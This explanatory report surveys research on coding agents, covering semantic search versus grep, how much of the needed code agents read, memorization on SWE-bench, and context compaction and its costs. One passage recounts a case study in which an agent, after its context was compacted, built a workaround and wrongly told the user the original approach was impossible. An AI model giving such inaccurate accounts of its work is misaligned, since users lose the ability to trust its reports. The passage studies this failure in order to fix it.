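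Lin and colleagues then gave the grep agent information about program structure using CodeAnchor, a program that writes comments into the source files listing each function's callers and the functions it calls. For example, a comment above `validate_coupon` might read `# used by: order_total`, and the agent would see it whenever it opened the function. With these comments, Codex's score rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, or six more tasks out of 274. It also made 1.6 fewer tool calls on average, out of about 35, but read about 10% more tokens. Denser comments that also traced data and settings raised the extra reading to 30% and didn't help the agent locate any more functions.

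The comments helped more with repairs when they changed which functions the agent named. On 80 of 500 harder tasks, Codex named different functions with and without the comments. The same repair agent fixed 48 of those 80 when given the list made with comments and 38 when given the list made without them, a gain of about two percentage points over all 500 tasks.

### Strong and weak models

A small model has more trouble guessing which word to search for. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained models with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to name the files that an issue concerns. Some models had only grep and other shell commands, and the others also had colgrep, a semantic search tool that runs on the user's computer. The researchers measured F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the model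 finds most of the needed files and names few others.

On 300 tasks in seven programming languages, the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B scored 17.0 points higher with colgrep than with grep before any training. The lead shrank to 11.7 points after the model learned from a larger model's searches, and to 3.8 after further training that rewarded it for finding the correct files. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the fully trained grep version was better at naming the exact functions, scoring 25.1 against 9.5 for the colgrep version.

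Semantic search also helped the small models work in languages they had not trained on. When the researchers limited part of the training to Python, the grep models lost 14.9 points on the other seven languages and the colgrep models lost 2.1. A model with grep has to write patterns that fit each language's syntax and naming habits, while a model with colgrep can describe what it wants in English.

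These results fit the Cursor staff's explanation, since training with grep removed most of the advantage of semantic search. However, Lasbordes and colleagues did not test larger models. The question-answering test also complicates the pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash had by far the largest gap despite being newer than the two Gemini 2.5 models.

An index has also helped a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent called SuperCoder with and without an index that combines embeddings, a call graph and keyword search. They ran 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python three times each. SuperCoder solved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it, and its cost per solved task fell from $2.84 to $2.30.

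They also ran OpenCode, an agent that relies on grep and has no index, with the same model. It solved 45.3%, and the difference from SuperCoder with the index could be due to chance (*p* = 0.087). The three set-ups differed more in how often a file that needed changing was among the first five the agent reached. This happened in 84.5% of runs with the index, 75.3% with OpenCode and 44.3% with SuperCoder when its index was off. OpenCode and SuperCoder without its index both had grep, so SuperCoder searched text poorly, perhaps because its developers had designed it around the index. Part of the index's gain may only make up for that.

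### Project size and wording

Evidence is mixed on whether semantic search helps more in larger projects. In Cursor's test with users, it helped more in projects of at least 1,000 files, and Flaherty expected embeddings to become more useful as codebases grow. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that semantic search's lead over grep narrowed with size, across projects ranging from about 13,000 to 861,000 lines of Python. Semantic search still led by 13.7 points out of 100 on the largest project and lost only on Django, a mid-sized one, by 3 points. The shop program is larger than any of these projects.

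Text search and search by meaning both get harder to use as a project grows, because grep returns more matches and an index contains more chunks that look alike. In CORE-Bench, for requests that concerned few chunks, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's first 100 results included 55.9% of the needed code in small projects and 48.2% in large ones.

The number of files in a change may matter more than the number in the project. Bhola and colleagues found that, on changes to three or more files, SuperCoder reached a needed file among its first five in 91.3% of runs with the index and 44.9% without it. The gap was narrower on changes to one or two files. However, the advantage on larger changes led to few extra repairs. SuperCoder solved 42.0% of these tasks with the index and 36.2% without it, a smaller gain than on single-file changes. Each group contained only a few dozen tasks, so these differences are uncertain.

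The wording of a request affects both kinds of search. Most bug-repair tests use the full text of a GitHub issue, which often includes error messages and names. Bhola and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers rewrote such issues in the style of chat messages, and some models' pass rates fell by more than 50%. Semantic search does not fully solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues also shortened their requests to resemble what people type to a coding assistant, and nine of the eleven untrained models in their main comparison then ranked the code to be changed less accurately. The shorter requests worked best when they kept exact details such as error strings, class names and web addresses, which grep also depends on.

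### The harness and its maker

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) also compared grep with semantic search, but on chat histories instead of code. The 116 questions came from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. The agents searched past chats and a list of dated events that a program had extracted from them. When the harness passed the search results straight to the model, grep was more accurate than semantic search in all ten combinations of model and harness, by 1.7 to 23.3 points.

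Little of that margin carries over to code. Someone who asks about an old conversation may well repeat words from it, but a bug report often describes behavior in words the programmer never used in the code. Chats also have no function calls for an agent to trace. In Chronos, the researchers' own harness, every run began with fifteen results from a semantic search, even when the agent could use only grep afterward.

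The effect of the harness is more likely to apply to code. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% of the questions in the Chronos harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. GPT-5.4's score in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the harness saved grep's results to a file that the model had to open. The harness also affected results in the two code tests where an index helped most, through the failed hand-offs to subagents and SuperCoder's weak searches without its index.

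Many of these tests also come from people with a stake in the result. Cursor reported gains from semantic search while it offered the feature, then reported no loss after removing it. Lasbordes's team includes the developer of colgrep, and Bhola's team works for the company that makes SuperCoder. Flaherty's finding is more persuasive in this respect, because Flaherty had expected embeddings to be much more powerful than grep.

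Flaherty still advises teams that already have an embedding index to keep it and offer it to the agent as an extra tool. But the agent may not use it. In a pilot on 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues gave Codex an optional call-graph tool, but it mostly used grep. Lasbordes and colleagues found that small models also often kept using grep until they were trained to use semantic search.

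## How much of the relevant code do agents find, and is that what limits them?

Coding agents usually open most of the files that a task requires, but they read only part of the relevant code in those files. Whether this explains their failures depends on the task. When the stronger models fail on well-known Python projects, they have usually found and edited the right functions. On a mix of projects in four languages, they more often miss the right functions.

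### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent read, and precision is the share of the code it read that was needed:

recall = needed code that the agent read / all needed code

precision = needed code that the agent read / all code that the agent read

Suppose fixing the coupon crash requires reading `order_total`, which has seven lines, and `validate_coupon`, which has five. The agent reads 40 lines of `checkout/total.py` around the crash, the first 50 lines of `billing/coupons.py` and, after a wrong guess, 10 lines of `checkout/cart.py`. Those 100 lines include all or part of ten functions.

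| Level | Needed | Read | Needed and read | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| Functions | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| Lines | 12 | 100 | 10 | 83% | 10% |

The agent has perfect recall for files and functions, but it stopped reading two lines before the end of `validate_coupon` and missed the `return None` that causes the crash, so only its line-level recall is below 100%.

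### Most of the files, half of the lines

*ContextBench* (2026) contains 1,136 repair tasks from 66 projects in eight programming languages. It draws them from four existing benchmarks, favoring tasks that few agents had solved or whose fixes were spread across the project. Experts marked the code needed for each task, which averaged about 4 files and 460 lines.

The developers ran five harnesses, all with GPT-5, on 500 of these tasks and compared the code each agent gathered with the code the experts had marked.

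| Harness | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 60.9% | 46.1% | 31.8% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 72.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73.3% | 47.2% | 20.3% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 71.7% | 58.4% | 19.5% | 51.2% |

OpenHands found nearly three quarters of the needed files but less than half of the needed lines, and four out of five lines it gathered were unnecessary. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only basic shell commands, yet it found the largest share of the needed lines. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the project, solved 20 more of the 500 tasks than mini-SWE-agent did. SWE-agent and OpenHands, which have special tools for viewing and editing files, solved nine more, a difference that could be due to chance.

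Changing the model made a larger difference. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.0% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36.4%. Gemini read more selectively, with a line precision of 52.9% compared with Claude's 37.4%, but it found only 31.3% of the needed lines, while Claude found 58.8%.

### Code that an agent viewed but did not use

An agent can read the right code and then ignore it. In the coupon example, it might read the test that requires `validate_coupon` to return `None`, then change that function anyway and break the test.

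*ContextBench* required each agent to list the code it considered essential before submitting its patch, and compared that list with everything the agent had viewed. The drop from viewed to listed code was about 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. The two models with the largest drops also solved the fewest tasks.

The developers conclude that agents often fail to use needed code they have already found. The evidence is indirect because the model itself writes the list of what mattered, and it might rely on a function without listing it. With only four models, the drop is also hard to separate from differences in general ability, since a weaker model may both write worse lists and fix fewer bugs.

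### The right file, the wrong lines

*SWE-Explore* tests how well agents find relevant code, without asking them to fix the bug. An agent receives a bug report and a project, and returns a ranked list of the code regions it considers relevant. The benchmark covers 848 issues from 203 projects in ten languages. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and two other general agents usually found the right file and ranked it early, but covered only 14 to 19% of the relevant lines. The five agents' scores were nearly identical. Running one agent with six different models produced the same gap between finding the right files and finding the right lines.

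The test's format lowers these figures. An agent may return at most five regions and 500 lines in total, according to Vaughan's blog post on *SWE-Explore* (2026). If the needed code is in eight places, the agent can't cover all of them, whereas during a real repair it could keep reading.

The researchers also tested how much of the key code a model needs to fix a bug. They gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the key regions, sometimes padded with irrelevant code. On easier bugs, repairs mostly failed when the models saw less than half of the key regions, and the success rate jumped when the share rose from 50 to 75%. On harder bugs, seeing more of the key regions helped much less. The Decoder reports that irrelevant code did little harm once the key regions were present.

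The ranked lists probably understate what agents read in a full session. If agents worked with only 14 to 19% of the important lines, they would repair very few bugs, yet the same harnesses solve most of SWE-bench Verified.

Vaughan's post also gives a correlation of 0.95 between repair success and the share of an agent's returned lines that were useful. This is compatible with the finding that irrelevant code did little harm, because under a 500-line limit every useless line takes the place of one that might have been useful, so low precision also lowers recall.

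### Searches that miss every needed file

The agents do worse when a request doesn't describe the code they need. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) took its queries from other stages of programming work. An agent might have to find the related tests from a description of a change, the other files concerned from a review comment on one file, or the source file at fault from the output of a failing test. The agents searched but did not repair anything.

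Across 287 such samples, the agents often opened none of the needed files. This happened in 27.2% of samples for Codex with GPT-5.4, 29.3% for Codex with GPT-5.5, and 35.2% for GPT-5.4-mini in a more restricted harness. The searches were short, with the GPT-5.4-mini agent opening about three files per sample and Codex logging about six file events.

An agent that finds a needed file must also find the relevant passage in it. The median needed file had 515 lines, and the relevant passage took up a median of 4.7% of its file.

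In a pilot on 45 samples, Qin and Xie gave Codex the needed files at the start and asked it to submit up to three files as its final choice. Its average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 32 to 63 out of 100, so it still chose imperfectly with the right files already in its context. They caution that they did not measure repair, so their figures can't show how many bugs go unfixed because of a missed file.

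### Who decides which code is needed

These figures differ partly because the researchers defined needed code differently. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the narrowest definition, counting only the files and functions that the developers' own fix changed.

| Study | What counts as needed | What agents found |
|---|---|---|
| *ContextBench* | Code that experts traced from the developers' fix and judged necessary | 61–73% of files, 46–61% of lines |
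| *SWE-Explore* | Lines that several successful agents read before fixing the bug, with additions after a check | 14–19% of lines |
| Qin and Xie | Files the agent should read next, excluding any it was given | At least one file in 65–73% of samples |
| Kim and colleagues | Files and functions that the developers' fix changed | 72–78% of files |

Kim and colleagues measured how much the definition of relevant code matters by scoring the same recorded sessions twice. The second scoring also counted the functions that call the changed functions or are called by them, along with the files containing those functions. The needed set grew from about one file per task to about twelve, and the average share that agents opened fell from 75.6% to 29.2%. The models ranked in the same order under both scorings, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

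Each definition has weaknesses. Counting only the code that a developer's fix changed leaves out code that an agent must read to understand the problem, and there may be other good fixes. The definition in *SWE-Explore* depends on what successful agents read, so it may count a file as useful because they all read it out of caution, or leave out a file they all skipped because they remembered it from training.

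Experts can mark code that the fix depends on but does not change. To check that the marked code was sufficient, *ContextBench* gave GPT-5 only that code and let it try the repair about five times. If no attempt passed the tests, other experts marked the code again. *ContextBench* also compared the code needed for two different working fixes on 82 tasks and found an average overlap of 95%. The experts' choices therefore seem to depend little on which fix they started from, at least for tasks with more than one known solution.

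### Right function, wrong patch

Kim and colleagues used their narrow definition to ask where failed runs go wrong. Their method, TRAJEVAL, compares an agent's trajectory with the developers' fix in three stages: the files it opened, the functions it saw and the functions it edited. They applied it to 16,758 trajectories from seven models in three harnesses, on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 382 in PolyBench Verified, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

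They assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it covered less than half of the needed code. If a run passed all three stages, they counted it as having edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. Setting the total to zero in `order_total` would be an example. On SWE-bench Verified, 60 to 69% of the five stronger models' failures were of this kind, in both SWE-agent and OpenHands.

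PolyBench Verified gave a different result. These are the failures of GPT-5 in SWE-agent:

| Where the run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Opened less than half of the needed files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but saw less than half of the needed functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Saw the functions but edited less than half of them | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited at least half of the functions, but the patch was wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

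GPT-5 went wrong while searching for or reading code in 60% of its failures on PolyBench Verified, compared with 11% on SWE-bench Verified. So the finding that strong models fail mainly at writing the fix holds on SWE-bench Verified but not on PolyBench Verified.

The 60 to 69% also somewhat overstates how well the agents search, because a run needed to edit only half of the right functions to qualify. Kim and colleagues classified 914 such failures in SWE-agent more closely and put 161 of them under editing the wrong function in the right file.

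### Agents that undo their own repairs

In the largest group of those 914 failures, 39.7%, the agent lost its own progress, which Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In another 97, it wrote an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it.

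In five of the 97 runs, the intermediate edit was identical to the developers' fix. Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark's tests on those five edits, and all passed. A harness that saved a version whenever the tests passed could have kept these edits.

Such a harness would recover few failures, though, because only 30 of the 97 edits matched the developers' fix exactly or nearly, which is less than 2% of the 1,607 failed runs in that part of the study. The 266 runs with repeated edits are weaker evidence that agents destroy correct work, because the discarded edits may have been wrong. In these runs, agents worked in the right file without settling on a repair, which was more common in longer runs. Damage to a nearly correct edit was about as common in short runs as in long ones.

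### Can poor search cause a wrong patch?

The two sets of findings are compatible partly because the tasks differ. In Kim and colleagues' study, fixes on SWE-bench Verified changed an average of 1.4 files, while *ContextBench* is weighted toward difficult tasks with scattered fixes.

A poor search can also lead to a wrong patch in the right function. Suppose a page in `web` tells customers when their coupon has expired, using a value that `order_total` should return. An agent might edit `order_total` without opening that page and get the return value wrong. Kim and colleagues' method would count this as finding the right code, while experts tracing dependencies might mark the page as needed and count a miss.

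Experiments that give agents the missing information are better evidence of what limits them. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified with a harness that displayed a message whenever the model opened a file the developers had changed, identifying the file as relevant. The model solved 70.6% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% without the messages, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the failures.

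In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much five kinds of correct information help SWE-agent. They provided the information at the start of each task and told the agent to trust it. They ran the agent with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three benchmarks. A test that reproduces the bug, along with the command to run it, helped most. On the two newer benchmarks, the calls leading to the faulty code and the definitions of functions used in the fix came next, followed by the exact places to edit. On SWE-bench Verified, the places to edit came second. A list of existing tests that must keep passing helped least. With all five kinds of information, the agents solved at least 97% of the tasks.

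Li and colleagues gave the agents the benchmark's own tests, so some of the gain might have come from seeing how the evaluator would judge the answer. They therefore replaced the test code with a description of the required behavior, and the gain shrank by only 4%. More than anything else, the agents lacked a precise account of what the repair should do. On their own, they wrote a test that fully reproduced the bug in only 20.5% of cases.

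Search still limited the agents. When they had to locate the edits themselves, they named 74.9% of the files and 48.2% of the lines that the fix changed, close to OpenHands's figures in *ContextBench*. On the newer benchmarks, giving agents the definitions of the functions used in the fix helped more than giving them the places to edit, and agents have to search for those definitions too. About 82% of those functions, excluding ones built into the language, belonged to the project itself.

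### Search without familiar names

SWE-bench Verified may also make search look easier than it is, because models have seen its projects in training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested what models remembered by showing each one a task's identifier and parts of the issue report but none of the code. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model produced details it had not been given, such as the affected file or the logic of the fix. For more than 18%, it recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

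They then altered the projects without changing what the programs did. They reworded the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` would become `Ledger` in other names too. A translator between the agent and the real project changed the names in everything the agent read and changed them back in its commands. Names in the issue report still matched the code, but names a model remembered from training did not. For the reordered and rewritten code, they ran the projects' tests to check that working features still worked and the original bug was still there.

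| Model | Solved, original | Solved, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |

Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini had the largest drop, but the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization. Among the other three models, renaming was the most harmful single change, lowering success by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewording the issue did not lower success for two of them and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

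GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the two models analyzed in detail, spent 81.6% and 83.6% of their extra steps moving through folders, searching, reading and running small experiments. DeepSeek more than doubled its steps and lost the least performance, so a longer search can make up for some of the missing familiarity. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, then submitted the same patch.

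The new names could have made the code harder for anyone to understand, since `Ledger` is a poor name for a database query. To test this, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.3% of them with either set of names and took only 8% more steps with the new ones. This suggests that memory was the main cause of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, but the test is small. The model solved only about 19 tasks. If that number had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could mask a difference that small.

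A model has no such memory of private code, like the shop program's, so it has to guess names and search longer when it guesses wrong.

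## What happens when the context window fills up?

A coding agent's history grows with every search, file excerpt and test run, and the harness has to shorten it before it exceeds the context window. Most harnesses act long before that, because a long history costs more and may make the model less accurate. They cut long outputs, hide old ones, replace old steps with a summary, or hand searches to a subagent. Any of these can remove something the agent still needs.

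### Sixty steps

Suppose the shop's developers ask an agent to rebuild the coupon system, and the work takes 60 steps that each add 3,000 tokens. Leaving aside the standing instructions, the last call contains the results of 59 earlier steps, or 177,000 tokens. The 60 calls together contain

3,000 · (60 · 59) / 2 = 5.31 million tokens

At Fable 5.2's prices, the input costs $42.48 without caching. With caching, the developers pay full price for only 177,000 of the input tokens, and the total drops to $2.44, excluding any charge for writing to the cache.

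Real sessions look much like this. *TokTier* (2026) analyzes records that *TraceLab* (2026) gathered from 43 developers, covering 4,265 sessions of about 84 steps each. The median Claude Code step re-sent 126,180 cached tokens and added 857 new ones. The cache also expires, and after a pause of more than an hour, only 17% of a step's input came from it on average. If the user took a break that long before step 60, that one call could cost $1.42 instead of $0.06.

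Most of the agent's history is tool output, so most remedies target it. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool output made up about 84% of an average step in a small test of SWE-agent.

### Does a long history make the model worse?

Older models lost accuracy as their input grew. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on bug repair and questions about code with inputs of up to a million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3%, and Qwen2.5's from 70.2% to 40%.

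In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), Raju, Ji and colleagues gave models 64,000 tokens of code, including every file the fix required, and asked for a patch in a single reply. GPT-5-nano solved none of 100 tasks, though it had solved 31% of them as an agent that worked in small steps. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7%. Input length was only part of the difficulty. Many patches had wrong line numbers, and the models couldn't run anything or correct a mistake. Raju and colleagues also found that failed agent runs were longer than successful ones, but point out that harder tasks take longer anyway.

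A better test is to run the same agent on the same tasks with a shorter history. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this by compacting the history whenever it reached a fixed limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a terminal, GLM 5.1 solved 49.8% with its full window and 54.3% with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 went from 59.2% to 61.4%, which is within the variation between repeated runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the 16,000-token limit lowered both models' scores by about two points, and an 8,000-token limit lowered them by six.

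Old text in a recent model's own history seems to do little harm at these lengths, and much of it is unnecessary. None of these tests included Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, or histories of several hundred thousand tokens.

### Cutting text before the model reads it

The simplest remedy is truncation, which harnesses also use on long search results. Suppose the shop's tests print 60,000 characters and the error from the coupon test is in the middle. Codex would cut the middle, so the remaining output would show that a test failed but not why, and the model would have to rerun that test separately.

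Truncating long outputs can add enough steps to cancel the savings. In *Context Has a Price*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured costs in more than 20,000 runs of open models. When they truncated long outputs, the agent's runs grew from 52 commands to 60, and the cost rose by 4% with cached tokens priced at one tenth of the normal rate.

Pruning is more selective. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) places a program between the agent and its tools. The agent states what it is looking for, and a small neural network scores each line of the file or search result and passes on only the relevant ones. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) drops the separate network and chooses lines using the agent model's own internal representations of the text. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that one model, MiMo-V2-Flash, solved by 3.8%.

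Pruning can remove code the agent needs if its stated goal is wrong. If the agent opened `billing/coupons.py` with the goal "how the discount is calculated", a pruner might drop the lines that cause the crash by returning `None` for an expired coupon.

### Hiding old tool results

A harness can also let the model read each tool result in full and remove it later. Observation masking does this by replacing every result older than the last few steps with a short placeholder, while keeping the model's reasoning and commands. The agent can still see that it opened `checkout/total.py`, but not what the file contained.

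Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summaries in SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, keeping the last ten results in both cases. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
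| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five rows. It solved about as many tasks as summaries in every row but the last, where it solved more. Both methods hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance with thinking enabled.

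The savings depend on the price of cached input, however. A cache covers only the unchanged beginning of the input, so when the harness hides a result near the start, the model has to process everything after it again at the full price. Masking all but the last ten results does this at every step. In the 60-step session, if all 3,000 tokens of each step were tool output and the placeholders were free, the input would cost:

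| | No caching | Cached input at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | $42.48 | $2.44 |
| Last ten results only | $13.08 | $12.03 |

Yang and colleagues measured the same reversal. With Qwen3.6-27B, masking cut costs by 19% when cached input had no discount, and raised them by 116% when it cost a tenth of the normal price. Another Qwen model showed the same pattern, saving 25% or costing 87% more. They give a rule for when a removal pays. If the harness removes *B* tokens, *S* tokens follow them, cached input costs a fraction *c* of the normal price, and *R* calls remain, removal saves money when

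*R* · *c* · *B* > (1 − *c*) · *S*

If cached input tokens cost 10% as much as uncached ones, removing 1,000 tokens that precede 5,000 others breaks even after 45 more calls. Fable 5.2's cached tokens cost 2.5% as much, which raises the figure to 195 calls, more than twice the length of an average session in the *TraceLab* records.

A harness can rebuild the cache less often by waiting and hiding many results at once. When Yang and colleagues applied their rule this way, with cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate, the two Qwen models cost 2 to 3% more than with the full history. The rule assumes that hiding results doesn't change what the agent does next, but agents took extra steps to recover what was missing. GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps, cost 13% less. The researchers tested only open models that they ran themselves, so the results may differ for Claude or GPT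 models.

### Replacing old steps with a summary

In compaction, the harness replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. OpenHands calls its version a condenser. According to OpenHands' *Condenser*, it starts when the history exceeds 120 events or the model returns an error because the input is too long. An action and its result count as separate events, so the 60-step session would be right at the threshold.

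The condenser keeps the first four events, which usually contain the standing instructions and the request, and roughly the last 55. A model, often cheaper than the agent's, summarizes everything in between. Wang and colleagues explain that the harness leaves the summarized events out of the model's input but keeps them in the event log.

Smith (2025), in *OpenHands Context Condensensation for More Efficient AI Agents*, reports that the summary records the user's goals, the progress so far, the remaining work, important files and failing tests. On part of SWE-bench Verified, the condensing agent's cost per step settled at less than half the ordinary agent's, and it solved 54% of the tasks, compared with 53% for the ordinary agent. Because the condenser waits for the history to grow again, it rebuilds the cache only occasionally.

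But the model has to write the summary before it knows what the next steps will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and several other agents build each new summary on the previous one, so anything left out of one summary is missing from all later ones. The agent can reread code from disk, but a user's remark or the agent's reason for rejecting an approach may not be stored anywhere the model can still see.

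*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which an agent using Qwen3.8-27B had worked out how to meet the user's request, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. Afterward it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the harness, Pi, does not show to the model that writes the summary.

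Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session from just before that point, 35 times for each of three compaction methods. Their own method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text verbatim, and tells the agent what is missing. It preserved the original plan about twice as often as Pi's summaries or a popular extension. Without compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. This is one case, and they were testing their own method, but they found the same advantage with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

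Nguyen and colleagues also avoid rewriting. At each compaction, their method drops tool results longer than 500 characters, shortens each command to its name and main arguments, and cuts the model's reasoning to 300 characters. It keeps the task description and the most recent steps in full and discards the previous compacted history. They compared this method with three alternatives, using Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and on KernelBench, where an agent spends up to 400 steps speeding up GPU programs.

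| Method | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Cost compared with full history | KernelBench, speedup | KernelBench, cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest steps | 72.8% | +9% | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 70.3% | −23% | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Hide old results, then summarize | 71.0% | −17% | 3.33× | $12.84 |
| Shorten without rewriting | 71.3% | −21% | 3.58× | $8.32 |

The differences between the methods on SWE-bench Verified are small enough to be due to chance. The methods differ more on the long KernelBench runs, mainly in cost, and summaries do nearly as well there as the new method.

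Summaries sometimes also reduce the number of tasks solved. In Yang and colleagues' tests, summaries were the cheapest method for Qwen3.8-27B at both cache prices, but the model's solve rate was 7.8 percentage points lower. For the other two models, summaries cost 22% and 28% more than keeping the full history when cached tokens were a tenth of the normal price.

### Searching in a separate window

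A subagent keeps search results out of the main agent's history. Cursor's Explore subagent uses a faster model to run many searches in its own context window, then returns only the relevant findings. If it reads 40,000 tokens to find the shop's coupon code and returns 500, only those 500 stay in the main agent's context for the rest of the session.

Information is lost at the hand-off, as often happened in the test by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues. A summary from a fast model can also be wrong, and the main model can't detect the error without reading the code.

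Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin and the editor Windsurf, trained models solely to find relevant code. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn gathering context. An ordinary agent may need 10 to 20 rounds of searching, one after another. SWE-grep has four rounds, and runs up to eight searches or file reads at once in each of the first three. In the last, it returns a list of files and line ranges, so the main agent reads the code itself instead of relying on a description.

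That format also made training easier, because a program can compare the list with a known answer. Cognition used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward came from a version of the F1 score that favors precision *P* over recall *R*:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 · *P* · *R* / (0.25 · *P* + *R*)

Pan and colleagues' score penalizes irrelevant code more than missing code. An answer that contains half of the needed code and nothing else scores 0.83, while one that contains all of it and an equal amount of irrelevant code scores 0.56. The ordinary F1 score is 0.67 for both. Pan and colleagues chose this weighting because they found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which it could usually find with a few more searches. In the *SWE-Explore* tests, missing code did more harm. The difference may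 be partly because Cognition's main agent could keep searching.

With the new subagent, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the same number of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks in much less time. The smaller model, SWE-grep-mini, generates more than 2,800 tokens per second, about 20 times as many as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Cognition's comparison.

### Reading the same code again

Agents often reread code. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, looked for this in 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. They counted a read as repeated if it returned at least five lines and an earlier read had returned all of them. Repeated reads occurred in 64% to 92% of tasks, depending on the harness and model, between 2.15 and 6.37 times per task, and accounted for 5% to 11% of the cost.

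In Claude Code, half of the repeated reads were of code that a subagent had already read. The subagent had returned only a summary, so the main agent reread the code when it needed it. In one Django task, it reread 105 lines this way, which accounted for 7% of the task's cost.

Repeated reads had different causes in mini-SWE-agent, which has no subagents and never shortens its history, so earlier text stayed in the model's context. Agents printed a whole file without line numbers, then printed part of it again to find the exact lines. They also reread code around an edit, because an edit made with a shell command may fail without any message. With MiniMax-M3, which had the longest runs, more than half of the repeated reads came at least ten steps after the first. Hu and colleagues suggest that old text becomes less prominent to the model as the history grows.

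Some rereading is sensible, since an agent should check its own edits, but removing text from the context window makes agents reread more. Yang and colleagues found that masking caused Qwen3.6-27B to fetch hidden text again about twice per run.

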